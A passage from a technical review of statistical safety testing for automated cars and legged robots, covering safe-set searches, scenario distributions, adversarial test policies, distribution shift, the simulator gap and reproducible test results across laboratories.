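The nearly perfect overlap for the first four systems is less impressive because the systems are deterministic and the cells are coarse. A run from a given centre always ends the same way, so repeated searches ought to find the same cells. Each centre represents states up to 10 metres and 6 m/s away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 57.6 metres to stop from 24 m/s and 90 metres from 30 m/s, so the required distance can change by more than 30 metres within half a cell.

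The search still found that the cruise-control system was unsafe in some states with a large gap to the lead car, a defect that is easy to overlook. These states left a notch in the system's safe set, which a convex hull would have hidden. When the gap is large, the system accelerates hard towards its target speed of 30 m/s, so it can be going too fast when the lead car brakes. For a similar reason, it failed every moving-lead and braking-lead test in the standard set of 48 from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

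The IDM has no such notch, but only because of a quirk in its formula, which squares a term that contains the difference in speed. As a result, the version with the weakest brakes applies them as hard as it can at a gap of 40 metres, with the follower at 12 m/s and the lead car pulling away at 25 m/s. A driver would find this absurd, but it prevents rear-end collisions and so enlarges the safe set. The cruise-control system had a larger safe set than this version of the IDM at short gaps and a smaller one at long gaps, so neither is safer at every gap.

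Weng and colleagues consider about 2,000 runs practical, since even at 30 seconds each they take less than 17 hours of driving. They contrast this with an earlier car-following study that needed hundreds of millions of runs to estimate a risk. Much of the difference arises because that study estimated the tiny crash rates of ordinary traffic, whereas a tolerance of 0.01 allows one run in a hundred to leave the safe set. On a test track, the number of collisions might matter more than the hours. Starting the search from the safe set of the IDM with the strongest brakes, instead of from all states, cut collisions from 75 to 26 for the version with 5 m/s² brakes and from 161 to 112 for the version with the weakest brakes.

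Openpilot was a harder test because it includes a neural network for perception and combines camera and radar data. Weng and colleagues ran it in the CARLA simulator, with gaps of up to 30 metres between the cars and speeds of up to 15 m/s. Its developer, comma.ai, doesn't design it for emergency collision avoidance, and it almost always hit a stationary car ahead when travelling at 4.5 m/s or faster. For the main test, they therefore had the lead car drive at a constant speed.

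Weng and colleagues also loosened the tolerance to 0.1, so the final count took only 66 runs. Openpilot behaves randomly, so the same start only sometimes ended in a collision. This is one reason the repeated searches agreed less well. Weng and colleagues report that Openpilot was very likely to be safe at any distance when v₀ ≥ v₁, where v₀ is the speed of the tested car and v₁ is the speed of the car ahead. The inequality looks reversed, since a follower is safe at any distance when it is no faster than the car ahead.

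*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses sampled scenarios to control a car through a safety filter, a program that checks planned driving commands and intervenes when they seem dangerous. The guarantee limits how restrictive the filter is. With a long enough planning horizon, the filter eliminated collisions in experiments with one vehicle and with several. The researchers concede that the guarantee depends on the distribution they sampled from, so it isn't an absolute measure.

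### Walking robots

A walking robot has dozens of moving parts, so a grid over all their positions and speeds would be too large to search. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* instead describes each test with only two or three variables. It tests six controllers on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the planar walker Rabbit, the two-legged Cassie and the humanoid Digit. A run fails if the robot falls over. Any unspecified condition, such as which foot is on the ground or how slippery the surface is, counts as disturbance.

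In the first study, a walking robot received a command to change speed. Rabbit could accelerate to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when commanded to slow abruptly from that speed to 0.2 m/s. With the same controller design, Cassie and Digit had safe sets of similar size, but one robot coped well with sudden acceleration and the other with sudden braking.

The second study switched the commanded speed back and forth at different frequencies. With a neural-network controller, Cassie stayed upright when the commands changed slowly, because it could follow them, and when they changed quickly, because it hardly reacted. It fell at frequencies in between. The researchers also report that the manufacturer's own controller had a similar problem on the physical Digit, which could fall if an operator moved the speed joystick back and forth rapidly. A firmware update seems to have fixed this. The report is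 an anecdote about a different robot and controller, but it suggests that such failures don't occur only in simulators.

On slopes, one of Digit's two controllers was safe in every state where the other was, and in further states. In the fourth study, the robots received a push every two seconds. Cassie resisted pushes from the left better at 0.2 m/s and pushes from the right better at 0.4 m/s. To find out why, the researchers let it walk without pushes. It drifted to the left at the lower speed and to the right at the higher one, by less than 5 centimetres in ten seconds.

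For one of Digit's controllers, the searches in the first three studies took 619 runs on average, each up to ten seconds long. The final count took 342 of these runs, which corresponds to a tolerance of 0.02 at 99.9% confidence, although the text gives 0.05 in places. Using few variables keeps the searches short but also limits the guarantee. If the simulator tends to push a robot at the same point of its stride, the result is little evidence about a push at another point. The researchers therefore assume that the unspecified factors follow a fixed, unknown distribution, which depends on how the tests are run.

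Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, tested Cassie in the same simulator with stricter limits. They used ε = 0.001 and 99.99% confidence, for which the final count takes 9,206 runs. The state consisted of the walking speed and whether the robot was speeding up, slowing down or walking steadily. The robot was pushed for one second at a time, with up to 40 newtons forwards or backwards and 20 newtons sideways. One of the two controllers was especially vulnerable to pushes from behind on the left when the robot walked slowly or backwards. A tester who tried those pushes first would find falls sooner with that controller than with the other.

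### Recorded traffic and physical tests

In *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) adapted the almost-safe set to recorded driving, some of it on real roads. They drew a boundary around the recorded states instead of choosing starting states, and used the recorded steps to judge how likely the car is to cross it. The boundary is an α-shape, which can follow dents that a convex hull would fill.

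The most detailed description of traffic has 17 variables: the tested car's speed, the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle in each of six surrounding zones, and the positions of two pedestrians. Splitting each variable into just two ranges gives 131,072 combinations, so even a long recording is likely to miss many of them. The method also requires recordings that reflect the traffic in which the car will drive, and successive moments of one drive don't count as independent samples.

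*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) reports controlled tests in which a pneumatic ram struck a physical Digit humanoid running each of three walking controllers. The paper describes the study as preliminary and leaves two tasks to future work: a more rigorous statistical analysis with more tests, and connecting the ram to advanced testing algorithms. A safe-set search on a physical Digit would put a lot of wear on the robot, since an average of 116 runs in the simulated searches ended in a fall or failed at the start.

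## How the scenario distribution affects the result

The braking car's failure rate falls from 13.3% to 3.3% when the tester draws starting speeds up to 10 m/s instead of 20 m/s, even though the car and the rule for deciding which starts are safe stay the same. A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the distribution of scenarios used to test it.

The scenario distribution can determine which of two systems looks safer. Suppose a second car brakes at 10 m/s², twice as hard as the first, but only after a delay of half a second. It needs v/2 + v²/20 metres to stop, which is less than the first car needs at speeds above 10 m/s and more at speeds below that.

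| Starting speeds | Brakes at once at 5 m/s² | Brakes after half a second at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 m/s | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| 0 to 10 m/s | 3.3% | 4.2% |

An authority that approved only the car with the lower failure rate would approve the second car after the first test and the first car after the second test. The two safe regions show that each car is better at some speeds, whichever distribution the tester uses.

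### When two test policies find the same safe set

A test also depends on how the other participants behave. In the letter, Weng and colleagues prove that under a certain condition two different test policies lead to the same safe set. They call this "safety characterization consensus".

In a given state, a policy's feasible actions are those it can produce there, however rarely. The critical actions for a set Σ are those that could take the system out of Σ at the next step under some disturbance. Two policies meet the condition if, in every state that the search samples, the same critical actions are feasible for both. The resulting sets then become identical in the limit as ε, β and δ go to zero.

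The proof relies on the search changing its set only when a run leaves it, so actions that keep the system inside don't affect the result. As the tolerance shrinks, the number of runs grows without limit, and even a very rare action that takes the system out of the set eventually occurs. The result therefore depends on which actions the policy can take, regardless of how often it takes them.

For example, the tester could wet the track before some of the braking car's runs, which would reduce the car's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s² throughout those runs.

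| Share of wet runs | Failure rate | Largest safe region |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | d ≥ v²/10 |
| 1% | 13.4% | d ≥ v²/8 |
| 50% | 15.0% | d ≥ v²/8 |
| 100% | 16.7% | d ≥ v²/8 |

The failure rate changes with every row, but the safe region changes only once, when wet runs become possible. The last row doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because a tester who always wets the track can't produce a crash on a dry one. It still gives the same region, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The region stays the same because every start that crashes on a dry track also crashes on a wet one. For the same reason, the companion paper's study of two cars found the same safe set whether the lead car always braked as hard as it could or varied its behaviour.

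### Why the agreement fails at a finite tolerance

With a tolerance above zero, frequency matters again. The starts between the curves d = v²/10 and d = v²/8 make up 3.8% of the larger region, and runs from them crash only on a wet track. If the track is wet in 1% of runs, about 0.04% of runs from the larger region end in a crash, so the region meets a tolerance of 0.001. It has a 41% chance of passing a final count of 2,302 runs. If the track is wet in half of the runs, 1.9% end in a crash and the region has almost no chance of passing. The two policies agree only when the tolerance is below about 0.0004. For any fixed tolerance, a policy can take its dangerous actions so rarely that the test misses them.

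The letter's two-robot study fits this pattern. The safe sets for the two policies differed in size at larger tolerances but hardly at all at ε = 0.001. Weng and colleagues count this as support for the theorem, but they compare only the sizes, and sets of equal size can contain different states.

According to the paper, the study meets the theorem's condition because both policies obey the same barrier constraint on their accelerations. That constraint prevents forbidden actions, but it doesn't guarantee that each policy can produce every permitted one. The random target and current state determine the ordinary robot's acceleration, and it is unclear whether this robot can produce every acceleration the interceptor can. A tester can ensure the condition holds, without knowing the tested system, by giving each policy a small chance of taking any permitted action in any state.

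### Whether any order of testing is better

According to the letter, a more dangerous policy that meets the condition needs fewer runs because it finds unsafe states sooner. A theorem that Weng and colleagues published in 2022 seems to conflict with this. Under the theorem, testing methods that cover the same states and actions, but explore them in a different order or with different probabilities, are equally efficient when averaged over all possible systems. The result adapts the "no free lunch" theorem that Wolpert and Macready proved for optimization in 1997.

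In symbols, let g be any sequence of m test results, and let A₁ and A₂ be two methods. Then

Σ P(g | f, m, A₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, A₂),

where each sum runs over every possible system f. Weng and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, and they ignore repeated runs.

A small example shows why this is true. Suppose there are only four starts and each either passes or fails, so there are 16 possible systems. Whichever start the tester tries first fails in eight of them. If it passes, eight systems remain, and whichever start comes next fails in four of those. Every method therefore finds its first failure on the first test in eight systems, on the second in four, on the third in two and on the fourth in one. The remaining system never fails. Using earlier results to choose the next start doesn't help, because those results provide no information about the untested starts.

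The argument depends on giving every system the same probability. Weng and colleagues justify this by saying a tester who knows nothing about a black box has to treat all systems as equally likely. They cite Corso and colleagues' definition of a black box, but that definition requires only that the system's internals be unknown and doesn't assign probabilities to the possible systems.

Equal probabilities are a strong assumption. With 10,000 starts that can each pass or fail, more than 99.99% of the possible systems fail in 48% to 52% of the starts. In most of them, a car might stop safely from 30 metres, crash from 31 and stop again from 32, all at the same speed. After 4,603 passes, the next untested start would still fail in half of the remaining systems. A tester who believed this would have no reason to test at all. (The zero-failure bound remains valid even then, because it holds for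 each system separately. Nearly all of these systems would simply never produce such a record.)

Real systems are more regular than systems drawn at random from all possible ones. Feng and colleagues achieved their large savings on two different simulated cars by using the same simple driving model to guess which manoeuvres were dangerous for both. Those guesses would have been worthless on a randomly drawn system. Weng and colleagues reply that such successes are not counterexamples to the theorem, because the systems are never true black boxes. They are right, but this also means that the theorem doesn't apply to those systems. They concede that it doesn't apply to the cars in their own study either, since engines limit acceleration, wheels limit sideways motion and a stopped car normally stays where it is.

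A good order of scenarios for one system can be a poor one for another. For instance, the two controllers for the walking robot Cassie were vulnerable to different pushes. Harder pushes were not always more dangerous either. When the robot was moving at 0.2 m/s and slowing down, it withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell after one of 10.

The same problem affects scenario libraries that experts build from police reports of human crashes. Weng and colleagues think these libraries worked well for decades with simple functions such as lane keeping. But a more advanced automated car may handle the situations that are hard for people and fail in others.

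### Measuring how aggressive a test is

The theorem doesn't cover test policies that can take different actions. To compare these, Weng and colleagues propose a measure based on safe sets. Let Φ₁ be the tested system's almost-safe set against the first policy and Φ₂ its almost-safe set against the second. The first policy is more aggressive if

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂,

which means that the system is safe from fewer starts against the first policy, and that all of these starts are also safe against the second. A pass against the more aggressive policy then carries over to the less aggressive one, within the tolerance and resolution of the test. A higher failure rate doesn't ensure this, because the two policies may cause crashes from different starts.

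Weng and colleagues tried the measure in a simulator on a straight three-lane road. The tested car followed or passed another car, whose behaviour the test policy controlled. One version of the tested car could change lanes to avoid a collision and the other could only brake. For each of five policies, they measured the failure rate in 1,000 runs from uniformly drawn starts.

| Behaviour of the other car | Tested car can change lanes | Tested car can only brake |
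|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and lane | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Brakes to a stop in its lane | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Cuts in from the next lane, then brakes to a stop | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Predicts the tested car's path and moves into it | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Follows a neural network trained to cause collisions | 40.7% | 41.0% |

The neural network is by far the most aggressive policy by failure rate. The ranking is less simple when it is based on the safe sets, which the researchers measured with ε = 0.01 at 99.99% confidence. Braking to a stop is more aggressive than keeping a steady speed, and cutting in is more aggressive than braking. But none of the last three policies is more aggressive than another, because each causes crashes from some starting states that are safe against the others. For the car that can change lanes, 31.5% of all states were safe against the cut-in policy but not against the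 network, and for 7% the reverse was true.

In one such start, the tested car is moving at 5 m/s and the other car is 10 metres ahead in the lane to the left, moving at 20 m/s. When the network controls the other car, it cuts in and brakes too early, so the tested car has time to stop. With the cut-in policy, the other car stays in its lane longer and causes a collision. A tester who relied on the network alone would have recorded a pass for this start.

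The ranking can also depend on the tested car. The network was more aggressive than simple braking against the car that can change lanes, but not against the car that can only brake. In the second case, 0.2% of the states were safe against the network but unsafe against simple braking. A difference this small may be due to chance or to the coarse cells, which extended 5 metres and 5 m/s to each side of their centres. The network counts as more aggressive only if every state that is safe against it is also safe against simple braking, so a single misjudged cell can change the result.

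Finding two safe sets for every comparison takes many runs, so Weng and colleagues also give a shorter procedure:

1. Find the safe set Φ₁ against the policy that is supposed to be more aggressive.
2. Start runs from Φ₁ against the other policy, as many as the zero-failure formula requires.
3. If a run ends in a failure, reject the claim that the first policy is more aggressive.
4. If every run stays in Φ₁, or the states outside it that the runs visit have a total probability below ε, accept that the first policy is at least as aggressive.
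5. Otherwise, search for the second safe set and compare the two directly.

In a test on the Cassie robot, the procedure compared two ranges of pushes and found the first at least as aggressive as the second. With the safe set for the first range already known, the comparison took 917 runs at ε = 0.01, while finding the safe set for the second range took 3,061. At ε = 0.001, the comparison took 9,206 runs instead of 18,482. The failure rates, 17% for the first range and 10% for the second, gave the same ranking in this case.

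The five driving policies form 20 ordered pairs. Ten comparisons ended after 917 runs without a second search, and four needed the full search, which took 2,398 runs on average. In the other six, a collision decided the comparison early.

### From the test distribution to the operating distribution

A bound on the failure rate in testing also gives a bound in use if the two distributions are not too different. As in importance sampling, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of scenario x in use and in the test, while F(x) is now the probability that the system fails in it. Suppose no scenario is more than B times as likely in use as in testing, so that p(x) ≤ B · q(x) for every x. Then

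failure rate in use = Σ p(x) · F(x) ≤ B · Σ q(x) · F(x) = B · failure rate in testing.

If a car completes 4,603 random test runs without a failure, the failure rate in testing is below 0.001 with 99% confidence. If the mismatch between testing and use is a factor of B = 10, the failure rate in use is below 0.01. To keep the rate in use below 0.001, the rate in testing must be below 0.0001, which takes 46,050 runs without a failure to show. In general, a mismatch by a factor of B multiplies the number of runs needed by about B.

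The bound covers the worst case, in which every failure occurs in a scenario that is B times as common in use as in testing, so it can be far above the true failure rate. If the tester draws the braking car's speeds from 0 to 20 m/s but customers drive only from 0 to 10 m/s, B is 2 and the bound is 26.7%, although the true rate in use is 3.3%.

If the two ranges are reversed, the tester uses speeds up to 10 m/s and finds a failure rate of 3.3%, but customers drive at up to 20 m/s. No finite B exists, because the faster starts have zero probability in the test. The test results would be the same even if the car crashed every time it went faster than 10 m/s. For scenarios outside the support of the test, the only limit on the failure rate is how often they occur. Half of the starts in use are faster than 10 m/s, so the tester can only bound the overall failure rate at about 52%, which is 50%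 for the untested half plus half of 3.3% for the tested half. More runs at low speed can't bring this bound below 50%.

The ratio B grows quickly when scenarios have many parts. If ten independent conditions are each twice as likely in use as in testing, a scenario that combines them is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Capito and colleagues measure the mismatch between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

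D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The number of runs required by the importance sampling method includes a factor of e^D. If use is uniform over one hundredth of the region that the tester samples uniformly, then D = ln 100 and the factor is 100, because on average only one test run in a hundred falls in the part where the system is used.

The same inequality applies to exits from an almost-safe set. On the tiled floor with the staircase, the robot is about 1,000 times as likely to be on the dangerous tile after one step as at the start of a test. With B = 1,000, the bound on the probability of an exit at the next step is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so it correctly does not rule out any probability.

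### Where operating distributions come from

To calculate B or reweight test results, the tester needs a model of the operating distribution. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea of an operational profile from software engineering. An operational profile is a probability distribution over the kinds of input a program receives in use. The paper treats an operational design domain as an operational profile without the probabilities.

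Ordinary driving automatically samples from the operating distribution, because each scenario appears as often as it does in traffic. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage of tests that accumulate miles. Tests that concentrate on difficult scenarios may find more faults without making the car much safer in use. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults could help less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

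Results from selected scenarios can still give a failure rate if the tester knows how common each group of scenarios is. The braking car crashes in 3.3% of the starts below 10 m/s and in 23.3% of those above it. If a share w of the starts in use is above 10 m/s, its failure rate is

3.3% + 20% · w.

The failure rate for the car with the delayed but stronger brakes is 4.2% + 15% · w. The first car therefore has the lower failure rate if fewer than one in six starts is above 10 m/s. A tester who publishes separate rates for each group lets users insert their own w, but the calculation still assumes that speeds and distances are uniformly distributed within each group.

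For cars, engineers usually get the operating distribution from a model of human driving fitted to large collections of recorded traffic. Capito and colleagues expect standards organisations and regulators to specify this distribution for official tests, and leave the choice of test distribution to the people who run them. But they couldn't apply their method to the highway test by Feng and colleagues because the traffic distribution behind it was not public. For walking robots they found no standard, so they assumed a bell-shaped distribution for the speeds and pushes.

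If a manoeuvre never occurs in 10,000 independent recorded driving situations, its true frequency may still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure bound applied to the traffic instead of the car. A model that gives the manoeuvre zero probability would then give a misleading B. Recordings are least informative about rare events, which mostly determine the failure rate of a good car.

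The tested system also influences which scenarios it encounters. If a cautious car leaves long gaps, other drivers will cut in front of it more often than they did in front of the drivers in the recordings. An update that changes the car's behaviour can therefore change the operating distribution even if other drivers' habits stay the same.

### Guarantees that allow for a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the test distribution and the operating distribution. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes statistical verification methods as brittle under such shifts. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI regulation, acknowledges that the reliability of these methods depends on how the tester samples scenarios.

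*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) shows the same problem in electricity grids. It studies programs that predict which single equipment failures would overload a grid, so that operators can skip the detailed check of the others. The researchers calibrated a limit on missed overloads using historical data, but the limit no longer held when the load on the grid drifted. Reweighting the old data could correct this in principle, but it requires the ratio of new to old probabilities, the same p/q that determines B. That ratio is unknown here because the controller's decisions change the state of the grid, so the researchers instead check a fresh sample from current conditions.

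*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) also avoids the shift between test and deployment conditions, by drawing N starts from the deployment distribution itself. The tester counts the k runs that fail, and the probability of a safe run then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. For 4,603 runs without a failure, this gives 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001, the same result as the zero-failure formula. The method requires that the tester can already sample the conditions of use.

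Other methods account in advance for a limited shift. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee gains an extra term that depends on the ratio of this distance to an "adversarial radius", the size of disturbance that the result already tolerates.

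The ratio appears because, if the average move is μ, at most a share μ/ρ of the probability can move further than ρ. Suppose the tester counts a braking start as safe only if every start within 1 metre of it is also safe. If the distances in use differ from those in the test by 1 centimetre on average, at most 1% of the starts move more than 1 metre, so the failure rate rises by at most 0.01. Unlike the bound with B, this one also covers starts that the test could never have drawn, provided they lie close to tested ones. But it is too loose for rare failures, since even a shift of 1 centimetre adds 0.01 to the bound, ten times a tolerance of 0.001.

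*LUCID* (2025) is a program that uses recorded state transitions to certify black-box systems with random behaviour. It works with a set of models that could have produced the data, and the user can enlarge this set to protect the result against conditions outside the recordings. A larger set makes any system harder to certify, and the user can't tell from the recordings how much larger the set must be to cover a future shift in conditions.

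*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) presents a monitor that predicts during operation, from the run so far, whether the system will violate its specification. Its statistical guarantee remains valid under a distribution shift. The monitor can warn of a failure in a particular run, whereas a test before release can only put an upper bound on how often failures happen.

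### The gap between simulator and world

A perfect model of traffic doesn't correct errors in how the simulator models the car. Suppose the simulated braking car slows at 5 m/s² and the real one at 4.5. From 42 metres at 20 m/s, the simulated car stops with 2 metres to spare, but the real car needs 44.4 metres and crashes. With uniform starts, the true failure rate is 14.8%, while the simulated rate is 13.3%. Reweighting the scenarios can't reveal this difference, because the same scenario has different outcomes in the simulator and in reality.

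According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that is easier than the real world gives false confidence, while one that is harder or has faults of its own gives false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures that never occur on the road. The paper cites earlier studies that found that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that failures found in a simulator reappear only partly on a physical vehicle.

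Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and real driving or try to reduce it. Of these, 76% try to reduce it, mainly by making scenarios, other road users and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 of the 235 studies report more than one kind of measurement, such as the quality of the sensor data together with the car's behaviour. A more realistic camera image doesn't by itself show that a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the road. Zhao and colleagues also find a lack of rigorous methods for converting a simulator's accuracy into a safety risk.

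The conversion itself is easy to write down. Let m be the probability that a random scenario passes in the simulator but fails in reality. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + m.

The difficulty is measuring m. A tester could show with 99% confidence that m is below 0.001 by running the same 4,603 random scenarios in the simulator and on a track, and finding none that passes only in the simulator. But if the real car passes all 4,603 track runs, those runs alone show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 0.001.

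A simulator can reduce the number of real tests needed only if engineers check its parts separately. For the braking car, engineers could measure a few dozen stops and find that the real brakes slow the car at 4.5 m/s², not the simulator's 5. Correcting that value would give the right outcome at every speed and distance, because the engineers have a formula for how stopping distance depends on the brakes. They have no comparable formula for a neural network that interprets camera images.

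## Repeating a test and getting the same result

Suppose two laboratories each start the braking car from 1,000 uniform random states. Their measured failure rates will usually be within about 2 percentage points of the true 13.3%, but the chance that both laboratories count exactly the same number of collisions is only about 2.6%. With 100,000 starts each, the estimates are about ten times more accurate, but the chance of an exact match falls to about 0.26% because there are more possible counts.

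This is a problem for a regulator who compares the measured rate with a threshold. If the threshold is 13%, one laboratory may measure 12.8% and pass the car while another measures 13.6% and rejects it, although neither has made a mistake. Two laboratories that each run 1,000 starts will reach opposite verdicts on this car nearly half the time, so a maker whose car fails has good reason to try another.

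Capito and colleagues call a test procedure β-repeatable if two executions on the same system give exactly the same result with probability at least 1 − β. They call it reliable if it is repeatable and never requires more than a fixed number of tests for any system in a stated class. A laboratory using a reliable procedure therefore knows the maximum number of tests before it starts.

### A hundred trials of one test

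The researchers used the published code for NADE, the accelerated highway test that makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, to run 100 full trials on one driving system. Each trial gave a different risk estimate. The number of tests in a trial also varied widely, up to nearly 90,000. For two other driving systems, which generally drove worse, the largest number was about 4,000.

NADE stops when the relative half-width is small enough:

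relative half-width = 1.96 · s / (√n · r̂),

where n is the number of tests so far, r̂ the estimated failure rate and s the standard deviation of the weighted results. With a threshold of 0.3, a laboratory that estimates one crash per million tests has a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.3 per million. Two laboratories could stop at 0.75 and 1.25, and both would have followed the rule.

The rule doesn't control the number of tests either, because s and r̂ depend on the system. The 95% confidence level is also doubtful. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the number of tests is chosen in advance, and lose their guarantee if the data determine when to stop testing.

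### Rounding on a shared grid

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, found a remedy for algorithms that learn from random samples, and Capito and colleagues adapted it to safety tests:

1. The laboratories agree on the accuracy and repeatability they want. These determine an interval width α.
2. The organiser draws a random offset α₀ between 0 and α and gives it to every laboratory.
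3. The offset marks the end of the first interval, which starts at zero. Further intervals of width α follow until they cover all rates up to 1.
4. Each laboratory draws its own scenarios, runs the tests and estimates the failure rate.
5. It reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its estimate.

Suppose α is 1.85 percentage points and α₀ is 1 point. One of the intervals runs from 12.11% to 13.96%. If two laboratories measure 13.28% and 13.39% for the braking car, both report its midpoint, 13.04%. They report different values only if a boundary falls between their estimates. If the estimates differ by d, where d is less than α, a random offset puts a boundary between them with probability d/α.

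The offset is the only random quantity that the laboratories must share. If each drew its own, their midpoints would almost never match. The laboratories must draw their scenarios independently, though from the same distribution. If they shared scenarios, a deterministic simulator would give both the same estimate with the same sampling error, so the second test would not check the first.

The organiser must also draw the offset without looking at the results. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (2023) calls such a shared random string a "certificate of replicability" and requires it to be independent of the samples. A laboratory that chose the offset after seeing its estimate could move the reported rate by up to half an interval, which may be enough to bring a car's rate under the threshold. Capito and colleagues suggest that the organiser share the offset with the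 test operators as a secret code.

A permanent grid would be simpler, but a system whose true rate lies on a boundary would then get each of the two neighbouring values about half the time, however many tests the laboratories ran. No other procedure avoids this. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) explains that even for a single coin of unknown bias, no procedure can be likely to give the same accurate answer each time it is run, whatever the bias. The probability of each answer changes smoothly with the bias, and a coin that nearly always lands heads needs a different answer from a fair one. Somewhere between them the most likely answer has to change, and at that point neither answer can have a probability above one half.

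The shared offset makes disagreement unlikely for any given system, but only on average over possible offsets. Once the organiser has drawn an offset, a system near a boundary will get split results in every comparison.

Rounding also can't correct for differences in test conditions between laboratories. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a project that evaluates robot-control programs on physical robots, reports that the measured success rate can change from 0% to 100% with the same props, task and program. Part of the variation comes from the people who set up the objects. One tester worked out which positions and orientations of a box made success more likely, and used them. Two laboratories whose testers place objects differently are measuring different success rates.

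### The number of tests

In the formula for the number of tests, τ is the largest acceptable error in the reported rate, and β is the largest acceptable probability that two laboratories disagree. The symbol ε now stands for the probability that a laboratory's estimate, before rounding, has an error larger than the allowed τ′.

If both estimates are within τ′ of the true rate, they are at most 2τ′ apart, and a boundary separates them with probability at most 2τ′/α. One or both estimates miss the required accuracy with probability at most 2ε. Rounding adds an error of at most α/2. The two requirements are therefore

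2τ′/α + 2ε = β and τ′ + α/2 = τ,

which give

α = 2τ / (1 + β − 2ε) and τ′ = τ(β − 2ε) / (1 + β − 2ε).

Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, shows that ln(2/ε)/(2τ′²) tests are enough. Impagliazzo and colleagues simplify the result by replacing (1 + β − 2ε)² with 4, its largest possible value, and Capito and colleagues use this version:

N = 4 log(2/ε) / (2τ²(β − 2ε)²),

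where log is the natural logarithm and β must be larger than 2ε.

For τ = 0.01, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 17 million tests. Without the simplification, 4.8 million are enough. Estimating the true rate to within 1 percentage point with 99% confidence takes only about 26,500. An exact match with 90% probability takes about 180 times as many because the estimates have to be accurate to 0.074 percentage points before rounding. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that the number of tests must grow with 1/β² for any method of this kind, so halving the permitted probability of disagreement takes about four times as many tests.

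Even 17 million tests are of little use for measuring rare failures at this accuracy. The intervals are 1.85 percentage points wide, so a car that crashes once in 10,000 tests and one that crashes once in a million will almost always get the same reported rate. Making τ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tests.

Capito and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, for importance sampling. It calculates the number of tests from the difference between the operating and test distributions and from an upper limit on the failure rate of any system that might enter the programme. The number is the same for every system, so the procedure is reliable by their definition. (In the printed algorithm, the formula for the reported value omits the offset and rounds to the nearest whole number instead of down, which can double the rounding error. The midpoint is the correct value.)

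One experiment ran the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that three different controllers had to keep upright after a push. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.4, each test programme took 145,800 tests, and all 100 repetitions gave the same result for each controller. For the simulated walking robot Rabbit, with τ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, a programme took 10,939 tests, and 35 repetitions gave the same result for each of its two controllers. With the usual stopping rule, every repetition gave a different estimate, and 35 of 1,225 comparisons ranked Rabbit's two controllers in the opposite order from the rest.

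The agreement is less impressive because the intervals are wide, at about 14 percentage points for the pendulum and 29 for Rabbit under these settings. Rabbit therefore has only about four or five possible results between 0 and 100%. The number of tests is also high compared with ordinary sampling using the simpler method, which would need about 3,500 tests for the pendulum and 870 for Rabbit at the same τ and β and with ε = 0.01. Capito and colleagues report that their algorithm generally needs fewer tests for similar performance, but it aims at an ε extremely close to zero, which few regulators would demand.

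### Letting laboratories sample differently

*Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the laboratories run the same algorithm. Each laboratory may use its own software, random seeds and test distribution, as long as its estimate is within γ of the true value with probability at least 1 − c. The laboratories then round their estimates to a common grid.

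The researchers base this on the stability of the running estimate. After each test, the new weighted result xₙ changes the estimate by

rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − rₙ₋₁)/n.

On average xₙ equals the true value, so each step tends to move the estimate towards it, while random fluctuations have less and less effect as n grows. The proof tracks the squared distance from the true value, as engineers do when they prove that a controlled machine settles at its target. The proof doesn't require every test to come from the same distribution, so a laboratory can use adaptive sampling, which shifts the test distribution towards informative scenarios as results come in. Weng and colleagues say that the approach also allows for a robot whose performance drifts, but the proof assumes a constant true value, and that value changes if the robot's joints wear out between tests.

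To decide when the estimate is accurate enough, they use the empirical Bernstein inequality. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that for n independent results between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most

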